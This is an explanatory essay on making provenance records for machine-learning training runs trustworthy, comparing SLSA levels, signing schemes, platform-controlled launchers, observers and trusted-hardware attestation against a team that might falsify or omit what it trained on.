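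This reasoning applies to a bad build that reports the hash of a good artifact. The reverse, where a build with approved parameters reports the hash of different weights, would be serious, and other Level 3 rules have to prevent it. If the parameters fully determine which steps run, and nobody can interfere with those steps, an approved build will run approved code and report the hash of what that code produced. But if the team can replace the cluster's launcher or log into the machines without a record, it could substitute another hash, and the control plane would sign it along with the correct parameters.

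Because model weights can be copied, even unforgeable provenance does not prove that a job did any training. SLSA explicitly allows a build to do nothing to its inputs. A job could download another developer's weights and save them as its own output while the 64 GPUs spend two days on meaningless calculations. Level 3 provenance would still correctly record the script and parameters the platform ran and the hash of the weights that came out.

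A customer who read the script would probably notice if it only copied a file. But ordinary training code also loads existing weights so that it can resume. Suppose the team obtains another developer's model with the same architecture, converts it to a Megatron checkpoint, sets the iteration count to 24,999 and puts it in the usual folder. When the team runs the approved code, Megatron loads the weights, trains for one step, reaches the planned 25,000 and saves the result. The final hash is new and the team ran the approved code, but almost all the training happened somewhere else. The external parameters include the path to the checkpoint folder, but the checkpoint itself counts as a dependency.

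Honest teams often resume training from checkpoints, so a customer cannot treat a resumed run as a sign of fraud. If the example run needed two separate Slurm jobs, the second job's provenance would cover only the second half of the training. SLSA rates each build separately from its dependencies, so a Level 3 rating for the final weights does not cover the checkpoint from which the last job started. To confirm that the team trained the model from scratch, a customer would need provenance for every job back to the random starting weights. Each record would also have to identify the previous checkpoint by its hash, which SLSA puts in a list of dependencies that the tenant is allowed to write.

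## The view that honest but unprotected records are enough for most uses

Many people who consult a training record work alongside the team that made it. They want to know why the loss jumped on the second day or which version of a corpus a model used, and they have no particular reason to suspect forgery. For them, an honest record that the team could have falsified is as useful as an unforgeable one.

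*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes attacks, in which someone deliberately alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintentional flaws discovered later. Stopping attacks requires protection against tampering. To deal with a vulnerability, people mostly need a list of what went into each product so they can find the affected ones, and an unprotected record can provide that list.

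The white paper advises organisations to start by capturing metadata and to improve its integrity over time, partly because adding record-keeping to an existing training workflow is difficult. However, it states in a footnote that provenance is useful for supply chain protection only if it is tamper-evident. The two statements are compatible if "protection" means protection against attacks.

### What Level 1 is for

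SLSA Level 1 is for projects that want some benefits quickly without changing how they build. The benefits SLSA lists are easier debugging, patching and rebuilding; an inventory of the software and build platforms that different teams use; and fewer mistakes at release.

Debugging is probably the most common use of these records in training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 silent errors, faults that lead to a worse or incorrect model without an obvious failure. User code and frameworks each caused 32% of them, and hardware caused 12%. If a faulty GPU corrupts the results of rank 26, the team has to find out which machine was running rank 26 at the time. It can look this up in log lines that give the rank and machine name, even if a restart has since moved the rank. Falsifying these lines would mainly slow the team's own debugging.

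A team can also use records to catch a release built from the wrong commit. Suppose an engineer in the example team tries a new learning rate schedule on a private branch, forgets to switch back, and starts the final two-day run from there. The experiment tracker's client records the commit. Before the release, a colleague looks for that commit in the company's main repository, can't find it, and stops the release. SLSA gives nearly the same example, a build from a commit missing from the upstream repository.

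The check works because the engineer doesn't know about the mistake and has no reason to hide it. But whoever does the comparison needs to know what a correct build looks like, which is why SLSA calls for producers to follow a consistent process even at Level 1. The check would miss a change the engineer had never committed, unless the tracker saved uncommitted changes.

### Finding the models that a framework bug affected

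Sigstore's project *SLSA for Models* also argues that if someone discovers a vulnerability in a training framework, provenance lets users quickly identify which models a vulnerable version produced, so they know which to retrain. Google (2023) made the same argument and added that this would reduce costs.

The example run takes about 2,900 GPU-hours. If a company had 40 such models and the flaw affected six, retraining only those six would take about 17,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 117,000 for all 40.

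A bug of this kind affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The job split most layers across several GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but they slowly drifted apart because one of DeepSpeed's optimizers applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to these layers only on the first GPU. The job raised no error and the loss looked normal. The developers noticed after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 3.3% on test data after 2,000 steps and by 4.8% after 4,000.

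Other teams that had used DeepSpeed would then have wanted to know whether their models had the same problem. They would have needed the DeepSpeed version, the optimizer and how the job split the model, all of which an honest team can record. A team also had no motive to falsify the version number, because nobody knew about the bug when the job wrote the record.

Such bugs are still common. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detection method on Megatron-LM and found three new silent bugs along with 11 known ones. One bug took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to move the loss 3% away from the correct value.

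The main framework's version may not be enough to trace such problems, though. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training software. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Of the 61, 27 came from software that the framework depends on, mostly Megatron-LM or code that adds new models to it.

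Some of the problems also appeared only under particular settings. When a job split DeepSeek-V4-Flash across eight GPUs, as the example team does with its model, some weights received eight times the correct gradient. A record for tracing such bugs therefore needs the settings and the versions of all the libraries. The hash of the container image can cover most of the libraries, as long as the job doesn't load others from outside the image.

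*SLSA for Models* is a proof of concept. It trains models on CIFAR10, a small image dataset, using GitHub Actions and Google Cloud, and leaves GPUs and training runs of several hours to future work. Its provenance comes from workflows on those build services, so the paper doesn't show that a launcher's records would be trustworthy. But the retraining argument requires only an accurate list of versions, which an honest launcher could also supply.

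### Who writes a claim before someone signs it

Organisations that share records with outsiders often want to sign them. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a "claimant model", in which the producer of a model publishes signed claims about it. Customers first decide whether they trust the signer's identity, and then check the signature. There are three kinds of claim:

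- **Integrity claims** give the model's hash.
- **Provenance claims** state that the model came from process *P* with inputs *I*.
- **Property claims** cover anything else, such as a benchmark score.

Each of them ends with the words "as attested by identity A". CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. An organisation first signs the model's files, then links each signature to those of the datasets and earlier models used to build the model, and finally adds structured claims about training that customers can check automatically against their own policies. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

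CoSAI acknowledges that the producer writes all three kinds of claim. It tells customers they can believe a claim if they trust the signer and the signature is valid, and can trust that signer less if the claim later proves false. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) want organisations to enforce such claims. They list six kinds of training claim, which the producer signs through Sigstore and binds to the model's hash. In the example job, most of the information in these claims would have to come from the team's own tools.

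| Training claim | What it covers | Who would write it in the example job |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Dataset names, versions or hashes, sampling rules | Megatron-LM for the paths, the team's script for any hashes |
| Code lineage | Scripts, configuration, commits | The experiment tracker's client |
| Dependencies and environment | Library versions, hash of the container image | The team, which picks the image |
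| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning rate schedule, batch size, random seeds | The training framework, from the team's settings |
| Compute context | GPU type, driver and toolchain versions | The tracker's client or the team's script |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, hashes of the logs and the output | Slurm for the times, the team's script for the hashes |

A "promotion gate" then checks each model before it enters a trusted environment, for instance for deployment or further training. The gate verifies any signatures and provenance, rejects unsafe file formats, scans for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The checkpoint has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing so a person can decide what to do.

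This position paper reports no results. It proposes testing the gate on malicious packages, malicious model files and models with backdoors, and measuring delays and false alarms. Until someone does that, nobody knows how often the gate would stop a bad model or delay a good one.

Tan and colleagues also do not specify which process writes the training claims before signing. They list forged provenance as a threat. A signature check would catch a forger who lacked the right identity, but it would not catch a false claim signed by the team's own job.

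### What a signer has to lose

A signature can still make a false claim less likely by making the signer accountable. A team can disown an unsigned text file or quietly replace it with a corrected one, but it can't easily do either if it has signed the file and a customer has kept a copy. A company that sells to hospitals or banks would risk losing contracts and being sued over a false statement about its training data, and the employee responsible could lose their job.

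Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing the models from every training pipeline with a Sigstore certificate, which can name either a developer or a workload (an automated job). Sigstore's public log helps the company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. If the certificate names a job that twenty people can start, the company is accountable for the statement, but no particular person is. If it names a developer, that person may have signed whatever the launcher produced without knowing about the second data path.

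Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false record has a 5% chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the team ten times what it gains from the record. The expected loss is then half the gain, so a team that cared only about money would still profit on average. A large company might lose far more than ten times the gain, while someone who uploads a model under a new pseudonym might lose nothing.

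The chance of discovery may well be low for training data. As Google points out, inspecting a model can't by itself show whether someone has injected bad behaviour. A customer would be more likely to learn of the extra documents from a former employee, a court case or an old checkpoint that still contained the second path. A signed record at least leaves the signer at risk of discovery for years after the release.

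Falsifying SLSA Level 2 provenance requires attacking the platform, so a team that did it could not easily claim it was an accident. A data path missing from a launcher record, however, could be an oversight, even if the team signed the record.

### Honest records are often incomplete

Oversights of this kind are common. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) studied 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that divides a machine learning pipeline into stages. Developers list the files and settings each stage depends on. DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a listed item has changed, and otherwise reuses the old result. If the list is incomplete, DVC may reuse an outdated result.

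The researchers replayed 38,083 commits and compared each stage's list of dependencies with the code and configuration files it appeared to use. Of the stages that ran Python code, 54% left out at least one of the project's own code files. Most of these gaps did no harm at the time, because the missing file rarely changed on its own. But in 3.3% of commits, DVC would have reused the result of a stage whose code or configuration had changed, and 31% of the projects had at least one such commit. In a manual check of 40 such cases, 36 involved a real missing dependency, and in 14 the change had plausibly affected the result.

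One of the projects estimates house values for tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois. Until August 2024, its lists did not include the scripts that the stages ran. In January 2024, a developer corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimates at 1 when it should have set 1 as the minimum. DVC would have kept the old evaluation results because the script was not on the stage's list. Nobody appears to have been hiding anything, and the maintainers themselves later added the scripts to the lists.

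The study also casts some doubt on rebuilding as a benefit of Level 1. The researchers tried to rerun stages from 40 cases using only what was in the project's repository, and failed in 32. Common causes included missing files and packages that the developers hadn't listed. Some failures may be due to the test's limits, such as the ban on network access.

These rates do not carry over directly to launcher records, because developers write DVC's lists by hand, whereas a launcher or framework copies many of its values automatically. Adding each stage's imported code to the lists automatically reduced the share of affected commits from 3.3% to 0.4%. But automatic records still have gaps. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that a library that logs data access has trouble covering every way a job can read a dataset, and that many training libraries let people add data or code to a running job. If a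 colleague had put the extra documents in corpus A's folder without telling anyone, the example team could have published an incomplete record in good faith.

### When a release depends on the record

A team has little reason to lie in a record used only for debugging. It has more reason if the company uses the record to decide whether the team may release its model. Suppose the company's gate blocks any model trained on data that reviewers have not cleared, and a review takes three weeks. The example team has already trained on the extra documents, so an accurate record would mean waiting for the review and perhaps retraining. If the team leaves out the second data path, it can release the model today.

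Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested tricks that teams might use against such a gate, including editing a failed result, presenting an old result for a new model and signing their own test results. A gate that only checked signatures stopped three of nine manipulations and faults. A stricter gate stopped eight, partly because its policy specified who could sign each result. Both gates let through an undeclared dependency. The researchers constructed these scenarios, so the results don't show how often real teams cheat.

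Even the stricter gate relies on authorised signers to report what they measured. It can reject a robustness test signed by the model team, because someone else can run that test on the finished model. But nobody else can easily repeat a two-day training run to write its record. If the company authorises the training job as the signer, the gate depends on the honesty of the team it is supposed to check.

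The gate also weakens the accountability argument. With so many honest omissions, a team that deliberately left out a data path could plausibly call it a mistake. The false record would also mislead the company's own engineers. If they later found private data in the extra documents and searched the records for every model trained on them, they would miss this model.

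## The view that a launcher can be made part of the platform

Torchrun's records are tenant-falsifiable because the team chooses the program, starts it under its own account and can change its files, not because of anything in torchrun's code. If the cluster's administrators controlled all of this instead, the same program could be part of the control plane, and a company's release gate would no longer depend on the team it is supposed to check. SLSA's definition of the control plane allows this because it doesn't exclude any kind of program.

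### Who could still falsify the record

SLSA advises customers to ask how well a build platform would withstand three kinds of adversary. Each can do everything the previous one can, and each has a rough counterpart in an AI lab.

| SLSA's profile | Counterpart in an AI lab | What this person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Project contributor | Researcher | Start builds, choose their parameters, run any code inside them, and build from a modified copy of the project's source |
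| Project maintainer | Project lead | Also start builds under the project's name and change its source code and build configuration |
| Platform administrator | Infrastructure engineer | Also run code on the platform itself, alter network traffic, use the signing keys and log into build environments |

In practice, a researcher who can write to the approved repository counts as a maintainer, whatever their job title.

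Moving the launcher to the platform mainly protects against the researcher, who could still train on the extra documents but could no longer leave the second data path out of the record. A project lead could get around this without forging anything, by adding the second path to the approved configuration and then starting the official run. The record would be accurate and match the approved commit. The attackers in the Red Hat case that Unit 42 described did much the same with an employee's account. To guard against a dishonest lead, a customer also needs evidence of how the commit was approved. SLSA's separate Source Track covers this, and its highest level requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch.

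The infrastructure engineer could still falsify everything. SLSA suggests asking a platform's operators how many employees have such access and whether a second person must approve its use. If a lab has 300 researchers and 10 infrastructure engineers, making the launcher part of the platform reduces the number of people who could forge a record on their own from 310 to 10. SLSA (2026) makes a similar point about shared build jobs on GitHub, which remove the need to trust developers but still require trusting whoever controls the shared job.

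### The same command in different hands

In Kubeflow Trainer, an open-source system for running training jobs on Kubernetes, the same torchrun command can belong to either the platform or the user who submits the job. Kubeflow's *Democratizing AI Model Training on Kubernetes* describes how administrators define the infrastructure in a template called a runtime, and researchers then submit a job that names a runtime and supplies the training code.

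Red Hat's *Running Kubeflow Trainer v2-based distributed training workloads* describes a runtime called torch-distributed, whose command is "torchrun". Every project on the cluster can use this runtime, but only the platform administrator can change it. If a job uses the runtime unchanged, the platform determines which launcher runs.

A project administrator can also write a runtime for a single project, for instance to use a different container image. The command in Red Hat's example is again "torchrun", but here someone in the project chose it. Anyone who creates a project automatically becomes its administrator, so that person could be the researcher. Kubeflow's *Runtime Guide*, by contrast, leaves both kinds of runtime to platform administrators.

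The job can also override the runtime. In Red Hat's instructions for submitting a job, the researcher names the administrator's runtime but sets a different command, which runs Python directly on a training script. The researcher can also change the image, and then even an unchanged "torchrun" command would start whatever program has that name in the researcher's image. A record that a job used torch-distributed therefore doesn't show that the platform's launcher ran.

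### What the move requires

To prevent such substitutions, administrators would have to reject any job that sets its own command or image, which Kubernetes policy tools can do automatically. They would also have to restrict which folders a job can add to the container. Red Hat's example adds a folder to supply the training script, but a researcher could in principle add one that places a modified copy of PyTorch over the installed one.

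The program that writes the provenance then needs its own account or machine. Even if the platform chose the torchrun launcher, it would fail this condition if it ran in the same container and under the same account as the training script. Processes that share an account can stop each other, overwrite each other's files and, unless administrators have restricted it, change each other's memory.

The signing key must also be out of the job's reach. GitHub offers a ready-made step that a project can add to its build job to generate provenance and sign it through Sigstore. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* puts the result at Level 2. According to Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a blog post by a developer who has worked on SLSA's tools for GitHub, this is because the signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the project's other steps, which might therefore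 get hold of the key.

Some of the information would still be reliable. Sigstore copies the repository, commit and build job from GitHub's identity token into the signing certificate, where the project's steps can't change them. GitHub's verification tool relies on these entries and ignores the rest of the provenance. But the certificate doesn't include the inputs that someone entered when starting the job. For the example run, such a certificate could show that the job used the approved commit, but not whether there was a second data path.

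For Level 3, GitHub recommends a reusable workflow, a build job that one team can maintain and many projects can call. Google (2022) had already built a prototype on this principle. The prototype ran the whole build inside the trusted workflow, which GitHub separates from the project's own steps by starting a new virtual machine for each job. The customer then has to check that the signature came from that particular workflow, and GitHub's verification command has an option for this.

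Moving only the signing step to a separate machine is not enough. In one example from GitHub, a reusable workflow receives a file's name and hash from the calling project and signs provenance for the file on a separate machine. This keeps the key safe, but the project has already built the file in its own job, and the signing workflow has no information about what happened there. A cluster would have the same weakness if its signing service accepted whatever record the team's script submitted.

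The last condition is a complete list of parameters, but a job description can refer to files without including their contents. In Red Hat's example, the researcher stores the script in a separate object on the cluster, and the job's command runs /workspace/scripts/train.py. The command would be the same for any script at that path, so the control plane would also have to record the script's hash.

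Resumed jobs need similar care. Red Hat's system lets a user suspend a job and later continue from the latest checkpoint in the project's storage. While the job is suspended, the team could replace that checkpoint. The platform could guard against this by hashing the checkpoint when the job stops and refusing to continue from one whose hash doesn't match.

Data left over from earlier jobs can cause the same problem. Teams often convert a corpus into tokens once and save the result for later runs. If an earlier job mixed the unapproved documents into the saved copy, a later job could train on them even though all its parameters were approved. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, even within the same project.

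New software versions can also make a complete list of parameters incomplete. SLSA suggests asking operators how they will keep future changes from adding parameters that the provenance doesn't record. This matters for launchers because they also take settings from environment variables and files.

### A fixed launcher that starts the team's code

In the least restrictive design, administrators install a launcher that runs under the platform's account and starts the team's script as a child process under the team's account. Slurm's slurmd daemon already starts jobs in roughly this way, so administrators of a Slurm cluster could extend it to write provenance.

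SLSA (2023) presents a counterpart for ordinary software, a Level 3 builder for GitHub that runs a developer's own command in a container. The provenance includes the container image and the command, such as "cargo build --release", which compiles a Rust program. An earlier tool recorded only the repository and the file that defined the build job, so customers had to read that file to find out whether the job had compiled the program or copied in a finished one.

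In the example run, a fixed launcher could fetch the approved commit itself. Before the script started, it could record the commit's hash, the image, both data paths and the environment variables. After the last worker finished, it could block further changes to the checkpoint folder and hash the weights.

The launcher would have very little information about what the team's Python code did while it ran. The script could change its environment variables, load a library from another folder or open a file that wasn't named in its arguments. The launcher would receive each worker's exit status, a number that normally indicates success or failure, but a script can return a success status after training on the wrong data or not training at all. A compiler command is more informative because the compiler is a known program with a fairly narrow job, whereas "python train.py" could do almost anything.

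The script could also download data or finished weights while it ran. Level 3 does not forbid this, and even allows a build to call a service outside the platform. Administrators could cut off outside connections once the inputs were in place, leaving only the network between the eight machines. The unapproved documents would then have to come from storage the job could already reach. They could still be in an extra file in corpus A's folder, unless the launcher also hashed the folder.

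The hashing would take little time. At four bytes per token, the 100 billion tokens take up 400 gigabytes. A program that hashes one gigabyte per second would need about seven minutes, compared with almost two days of training.

### An observer in a neighbouring container

Administrators could instead leave the launcher to the team and place an observer in a second container on each machine. Kubernetes can run several containers in a group called a pod, where each has its own file system but can share folders with the others. The observer could hash the data and checkpoints in shared folders throughout the run, so it would detect if a checkpoint changed after the job saved it. With additional privileges, it could also list the training container's processes and read their commands and the environment variables they started with. It would have to get the exit status from Kubernetes because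 it didn't start the processes.

The observer could detect some changes that a launcher would miss, such as an extra program starting on the second day. But it would miss documents that the workers read from a folder it didn't share or received over an encrypted connection. Even a complete list of the files the workers opened wouldn't show which ones they used for training. A script might open the unapproved documents only to count them, or copy them into memory and train on them hours later.

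The platform would have to add the observer to every job automatically, since a researcher who wrote the full job description could leave it out or replace it. The observer's container and the training container would normally share the machine's operating system kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let the training code take over the observer. Keeping the signing key on a management machine would protect the key, but that machine might still sign false reports from a compromised observer.

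For a new cluster, a fixed launcher seems the better starting point. It has direct access to the parameters and can control when the weights are hashed, while an observer has to reconstruct both from outside. The observer is more useful as an addition to the launcher, particularly for long runs with many checkpoints.

### A service that accepts only data and settings

The remaining option is not to run the team's code at all. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Ghent University that works this way. A user uploads a dataset, a model file and training parameters, but has no shell and can't supply a script. The platform trains the model with a fixed workflow, currently limited to classification and regression in TensorFlow, another machine learning library. It hashes the inputs and outputs, records the container image and settings, and signs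 an AI bill of materials, which lists everything that went into the model.

The example team would have trouble hiding its extra documents from such a service, which would hash the dataset after the upload. The hash would differ from that of the corpus the reviewers had cleared, even if the folder had the same name. Uploading another developer's nearly finished model would not work well either, because the record would include the starting model's hash. The customer would still need to know the correct hash for corpus A, and the record would not show how the starting model had been trained.

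Recording added little time. On one Nvidia RTX 3060, a consumer GPU, training took 13 seconds for 5 passes through the data and 231 seconds for 100. Generating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, regardless of the length of the run. That is 3% of the training time for the shortest run and less than 0.2% for the longest. These jobs were tiny, and the prototype's workers each process separate jobs, so the experiments do not show how the design would perform on one job across eight machines.

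Users can still try to run their own code by hiding it in a model file. Files for Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, can contain a "Lambda layer", which may run arbitrary code when a program loads the file. AIBoMGen uses Keras's safe loading mode and runs training in a restricted container, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that someone might bypass these measures. A bypass could be serious because the same worker trains the model, hashes the files and signs the record. It would be safer to sign the record on a separate machine.

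They also suggest that each organisation could control its own signing key in a production version. This would undo much of the benefit, because the tenant would again hold the key.

The three designs differ mainly in what they can record without relying on the team.

| | Fixed launcher | Neighbouring observer | Service without user code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Recorded before the script starts | Visible with extra privileges | Set by the service |
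| Environment | Starting values | Starting values, with extra privileges | Set by the service |
| Files | Inputs it fetches or hashes, and the final weights | Shared folders, including checkpoints during the run | All uploaded inputs and all outputs |
| Exit status | Directly from each process | From Kubernetes | From the service's own program |
| What it misses | Most of what the Python code does | Activity in memory, private folders and encrypted connections | Harmful content in valid data, and any code hidden in a model file |

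A signature from the platform could make all of these records look equally authoritative. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule that would help. Someone other than the source of a piece of evidence decides in advance which properties that source can establish, and a verifier rejects evidence that includes claims about anything else. Under this rule, a fixed launcher could attest to the command, the image and the hash of the weights. If its record also included a claim that the model had trained only on corpus A, the verifier would reject the record. Koch developed the rule for software, firmware and circuit boards and has not shown how well it works in production.

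### The cost to researchers

AIBoMGen's guarantees depend on a restriction that most research teams would find unacceptable. A researcher who wants to try a new optimizer has to wait until the platform's developers have checked it and added it to the workflow. Vandendriessche and colleagues present this as a tradeoff for avoiding the special hardware that systems such as Atlas use to isolate training. The restriction is easier to accept for routine work. For example, Kubeflow has ready-made runtimes for adapting three small language models with TorchTune, a PyTorch library, as well as runtimes for custom PyTorch and DeepSpeed code.

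A fixed launcher lets researchers keep their own code, but they have to work more formally. Red Hat's Python tools let a researcher write a training function in a notebook and send it straight to the cluster. The platform could record the function's text, but a customer would have no reviewed commit to compare it with. SLSA warns that customers can't realistically check a list of commands that changes with every build. It recommends putting the commands in a configuration file in the source repository and recording only the repository as a parameter. A researcher who wanted to lower the learning rate mid-run would then have to commit the change before resuming.

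Not every run needs to use the platform's launcher. GitHub advises against signing frequent builds that are only for automated testing, and a lab could likewise let researchers use their own launcher for short experiments. But an experiment sometimes turns out well enough to release. If the example team had started its run outside the platform's launcher, it would have to run the training again, using another 2,900 GPU-hours, to get a better record. Using the fixed launcher for every large run from the start would avoid this, and recording takes only minutes.

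People who run build systems have mixed views on how practical this is. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies. A major theme was that provenance can't be trusted unless it is clear which workload ran the build. Participants described identity tokens that behaved inconsistently, and many were unsure how to apply SLSA's levels. Some preferred cloud machines for their isolation, while others wanted to run their own for visibility and control. They agreed that developers are more likely to adopt security measures that fit into their existing work. Ten people are too few to represent the industry, but their difficulties arose with ordinary software, where builds are usually much shorter and simpler than training runs.

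The participants also discussed producing attestations for individual training steps. This would let a lab introduce a platform launcher gradually, perhaps starting with the final training run and leaving data preparation to the researchers. But if the researchers' scripts had already mixed the unapproved documents into corpus A, the launcher would record the hash of the mixture. The customer would also need a reliable record of the data preparation.

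## The view that trusted hardware can vouch for the launcher

If the launcher moves to the platform's side, customers still depend on whoever runs the platform, which may be the company that trained the model. A trusted execution environment could reduce this dependence. This processor feature isolates code from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators, and signs a statement identifying the code it loaded. The signing key comes from the processor, so customers rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the team.

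Current versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the memory of this "confidential virtual machine" with a key that the host machine's software never has.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what a confidential virtual machine has loaded. Suppose the example team puts Linux, torchrun and a small recording program into a disk image. The check then has four steps:

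1. The customer, or an auditor the customer trusts, inspects the image's source code and calculates the hash that a genuine copy should produce. This is the reference value.
2. When a machine starts the image, a security component in the processor hashes each layer of software before it runs. The combined hash is the measurement.
3. The recording program asks for a report and supplies a short value of its own, such as the hash of its provenance record. The processor signs the measurement and this value together.
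4. The customer follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the manufacturer, compares the measurement with the reference value, and compares the hash in the report with the record.

A customer who contacts a running machine can also send a random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

The reference value must come from outside the team, because the team could supply the hash of an image with a modified launcher. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a build system from the company Confidential.ai that solves this with a reproducible image. Anyone can build the image from public source code and calculate the expected measurement. Kettle writes provenance in SLSA's format and puts the document's hash in the report, so the processor's signature covers the provenance too.

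Trusted hardware makes it possible to believe a launcher's record even if the team owns all eight machines and has administrator rights on them. If the team replaces torchrun with a patched copy before startup, the measurement no longer matches the reference value. If it tries to change the recording program's memory from the host, the processor detects the change. If it edits the record afterwards, the record no longer matches the hash in the report. The team can still pause or stop the virtual machine, but that doesn't falsify the record. An infrastructure engineer with full access to the host's software would face the same obstacles.

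### Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, applies this idea to machine learning, from data preparation to deployment. It assumes that the company running the machines, the site distributing the models and even the model's producer may be dishonest.

The prototype works with Kubeflow, which also includes a system for running machine learning pipelines. An observer in a neighbouring container follows each pipeline through Kubeflow's records of runs, artifacts and events. It hashes the inputs and outputs, and records which dataset led to which checkpoint and which checkpoint became the final model. A separate service gets attestations from Intel TDX and checks measurements of the system's components. The observer combines all this into a signed document in C2PA format, a standard that photographers and news organisations use to record the origin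 of images.

The documents go into a transparency log, a public or shared list where operators can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. Spoczynski and colleagues extended Rekor, Sigstore's log, to check the signatures and measurements before it accepts a document. The log also holds the expected hashes of datasets, models and system components. Each new document includes the hashes of the documents for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages.

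In the running example, Atlas, like AIBoMGen, could reveal an extra file in corpus A's folder by its hash. It would also link a resumed run to the job that produced the starting checkpoint. The second data path is harder to detect because the log can contain only what the observer has captured, though Spoczynski and colleagues say the log makes it possible to detect undeclared inputs. Their security analysis is a written argument and includes no test in which someone tries to hide a dataset.

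They tried the prototype in two case studies. In one, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, by training it further for a particular task. In the other, they fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, in versions based on two language models with about 2 billion parameters each. The reranker ran on Intel Xeon processors.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from generating the documents. Caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half. If the 8% limit held for the example run, the delay would be at most about three and a half hours. But the example job uses 64 GPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues list distributed training as future work. Distributed training would require several trusted execution environments to attest to each other and protect the messages between them. Spoczynski and colleagues also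 report that support for attesting GPUs is poor and that traditional job schedulers often lack the detailed monitoring attestation needs. Slurm users would therefore probably face more work than Kubeflow users.

### What the measurement leaves out

The main objection is that a measurement identifies the code loaded at the start, but a launcher's purpose is to run other code. If the image contains only Linux, torchrun and the recording program, the approved run and the run with the extra documents have the same measurement.

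*Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that a basic SEV-SNP report covers only the virtual machine's firmware, the software that starts it. Measured direct boot adds the operating system's kernel, the kernel's settings and a small initial file system. Containers, applications and configuration loaded later are not measured unless the image includes a program to measure them.

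The training code could also falsify the record from inside the virtual machine, because the processor protects the machine from the host but does not protect the programs in it from each other. A script that gains administrator rights there can change the recording program's memory. A script with access to the attestation interface may not need to, because the processor signs whatever short value the software in the virtual machine supplies. The script could submit the hash of a false record and receive a genuine signature covering both that hash and the correct measurement. The team could then sign false records, just as it could with a signing key inside the job.

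A useful report therefore depends on fixing or measuring everything that arrives after the start.

| What arrives later | How the team could misuse it | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | Start a different script | Hash the commit before running any of it |
| Python packages | Install a modified library, or point PYTHONPATH to one | Put all packages in the measured image and make it read-only |
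| Configuration | Add a data path on the command line or in an environment variable | Keep the full command and settings in the hashed commit |
| Data | Put extra documents in corpus A's folder | Hash every file and reject any that is not on an approved list |
| Starting checkpoint | Load a nearly finished model | Hash the checkpoint and require a report for the job that made it |
| Access during the run | Log in, or download data | Disable logins and block outside connections |

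A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a design for companies that want to keep their code private. The processor signs the hash of three values, *d* = (*h*<sub>S</sub>, *h*<sub>Conf</sub>, *m*<sub>B</sub>), where *h*<sub>S</sub> is the hash of the source code, *h*<sub>Conf</sub> the hash of the build configuration and *m*<sub>B</sub> the measurement of the result. The report certifies that this source, under *some* configuration with this hash, produced this result. A customer given only the three values for the example run could not tell whether the configuration contained a second data path. An auditor with access to the configuration file could check this and publish the approved hash.

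### Separating the recorder from the build

In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) address attacks from inside the confidential virtual machine. They note that attestation guarantees "stop at boot time" and that processors generally can't place one trusted execution environment inside another. They therefore run the build in a sandbox, a restricted area within the virtual machine, while a small program called the Enclave Client keeps the record from outside the sandbox. The hardware protects the Enclave Client from the host, and the sandbox protects it from the build.

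A fresh virtual machine starts from a public image, and the Enclave Client sets up the sandbox. A program in the sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and sends the hash to the Enclave Client. The Enclave Client accepts this hash only once, before any of the downloaded code runs, so that code cannot replace it later. From then on, the Enclave Client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted. When the build ends, the sandbox sends the hash of the output, and the Enclave Client requests a report that covers the image, the source hash and the output hash. The host then destroys the virtual machine.

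The output hash comes from the untrusted side, but this does little harm because the customer will compare it with the file they received. SLSA lets tenants supply the output hash for similar reasons.

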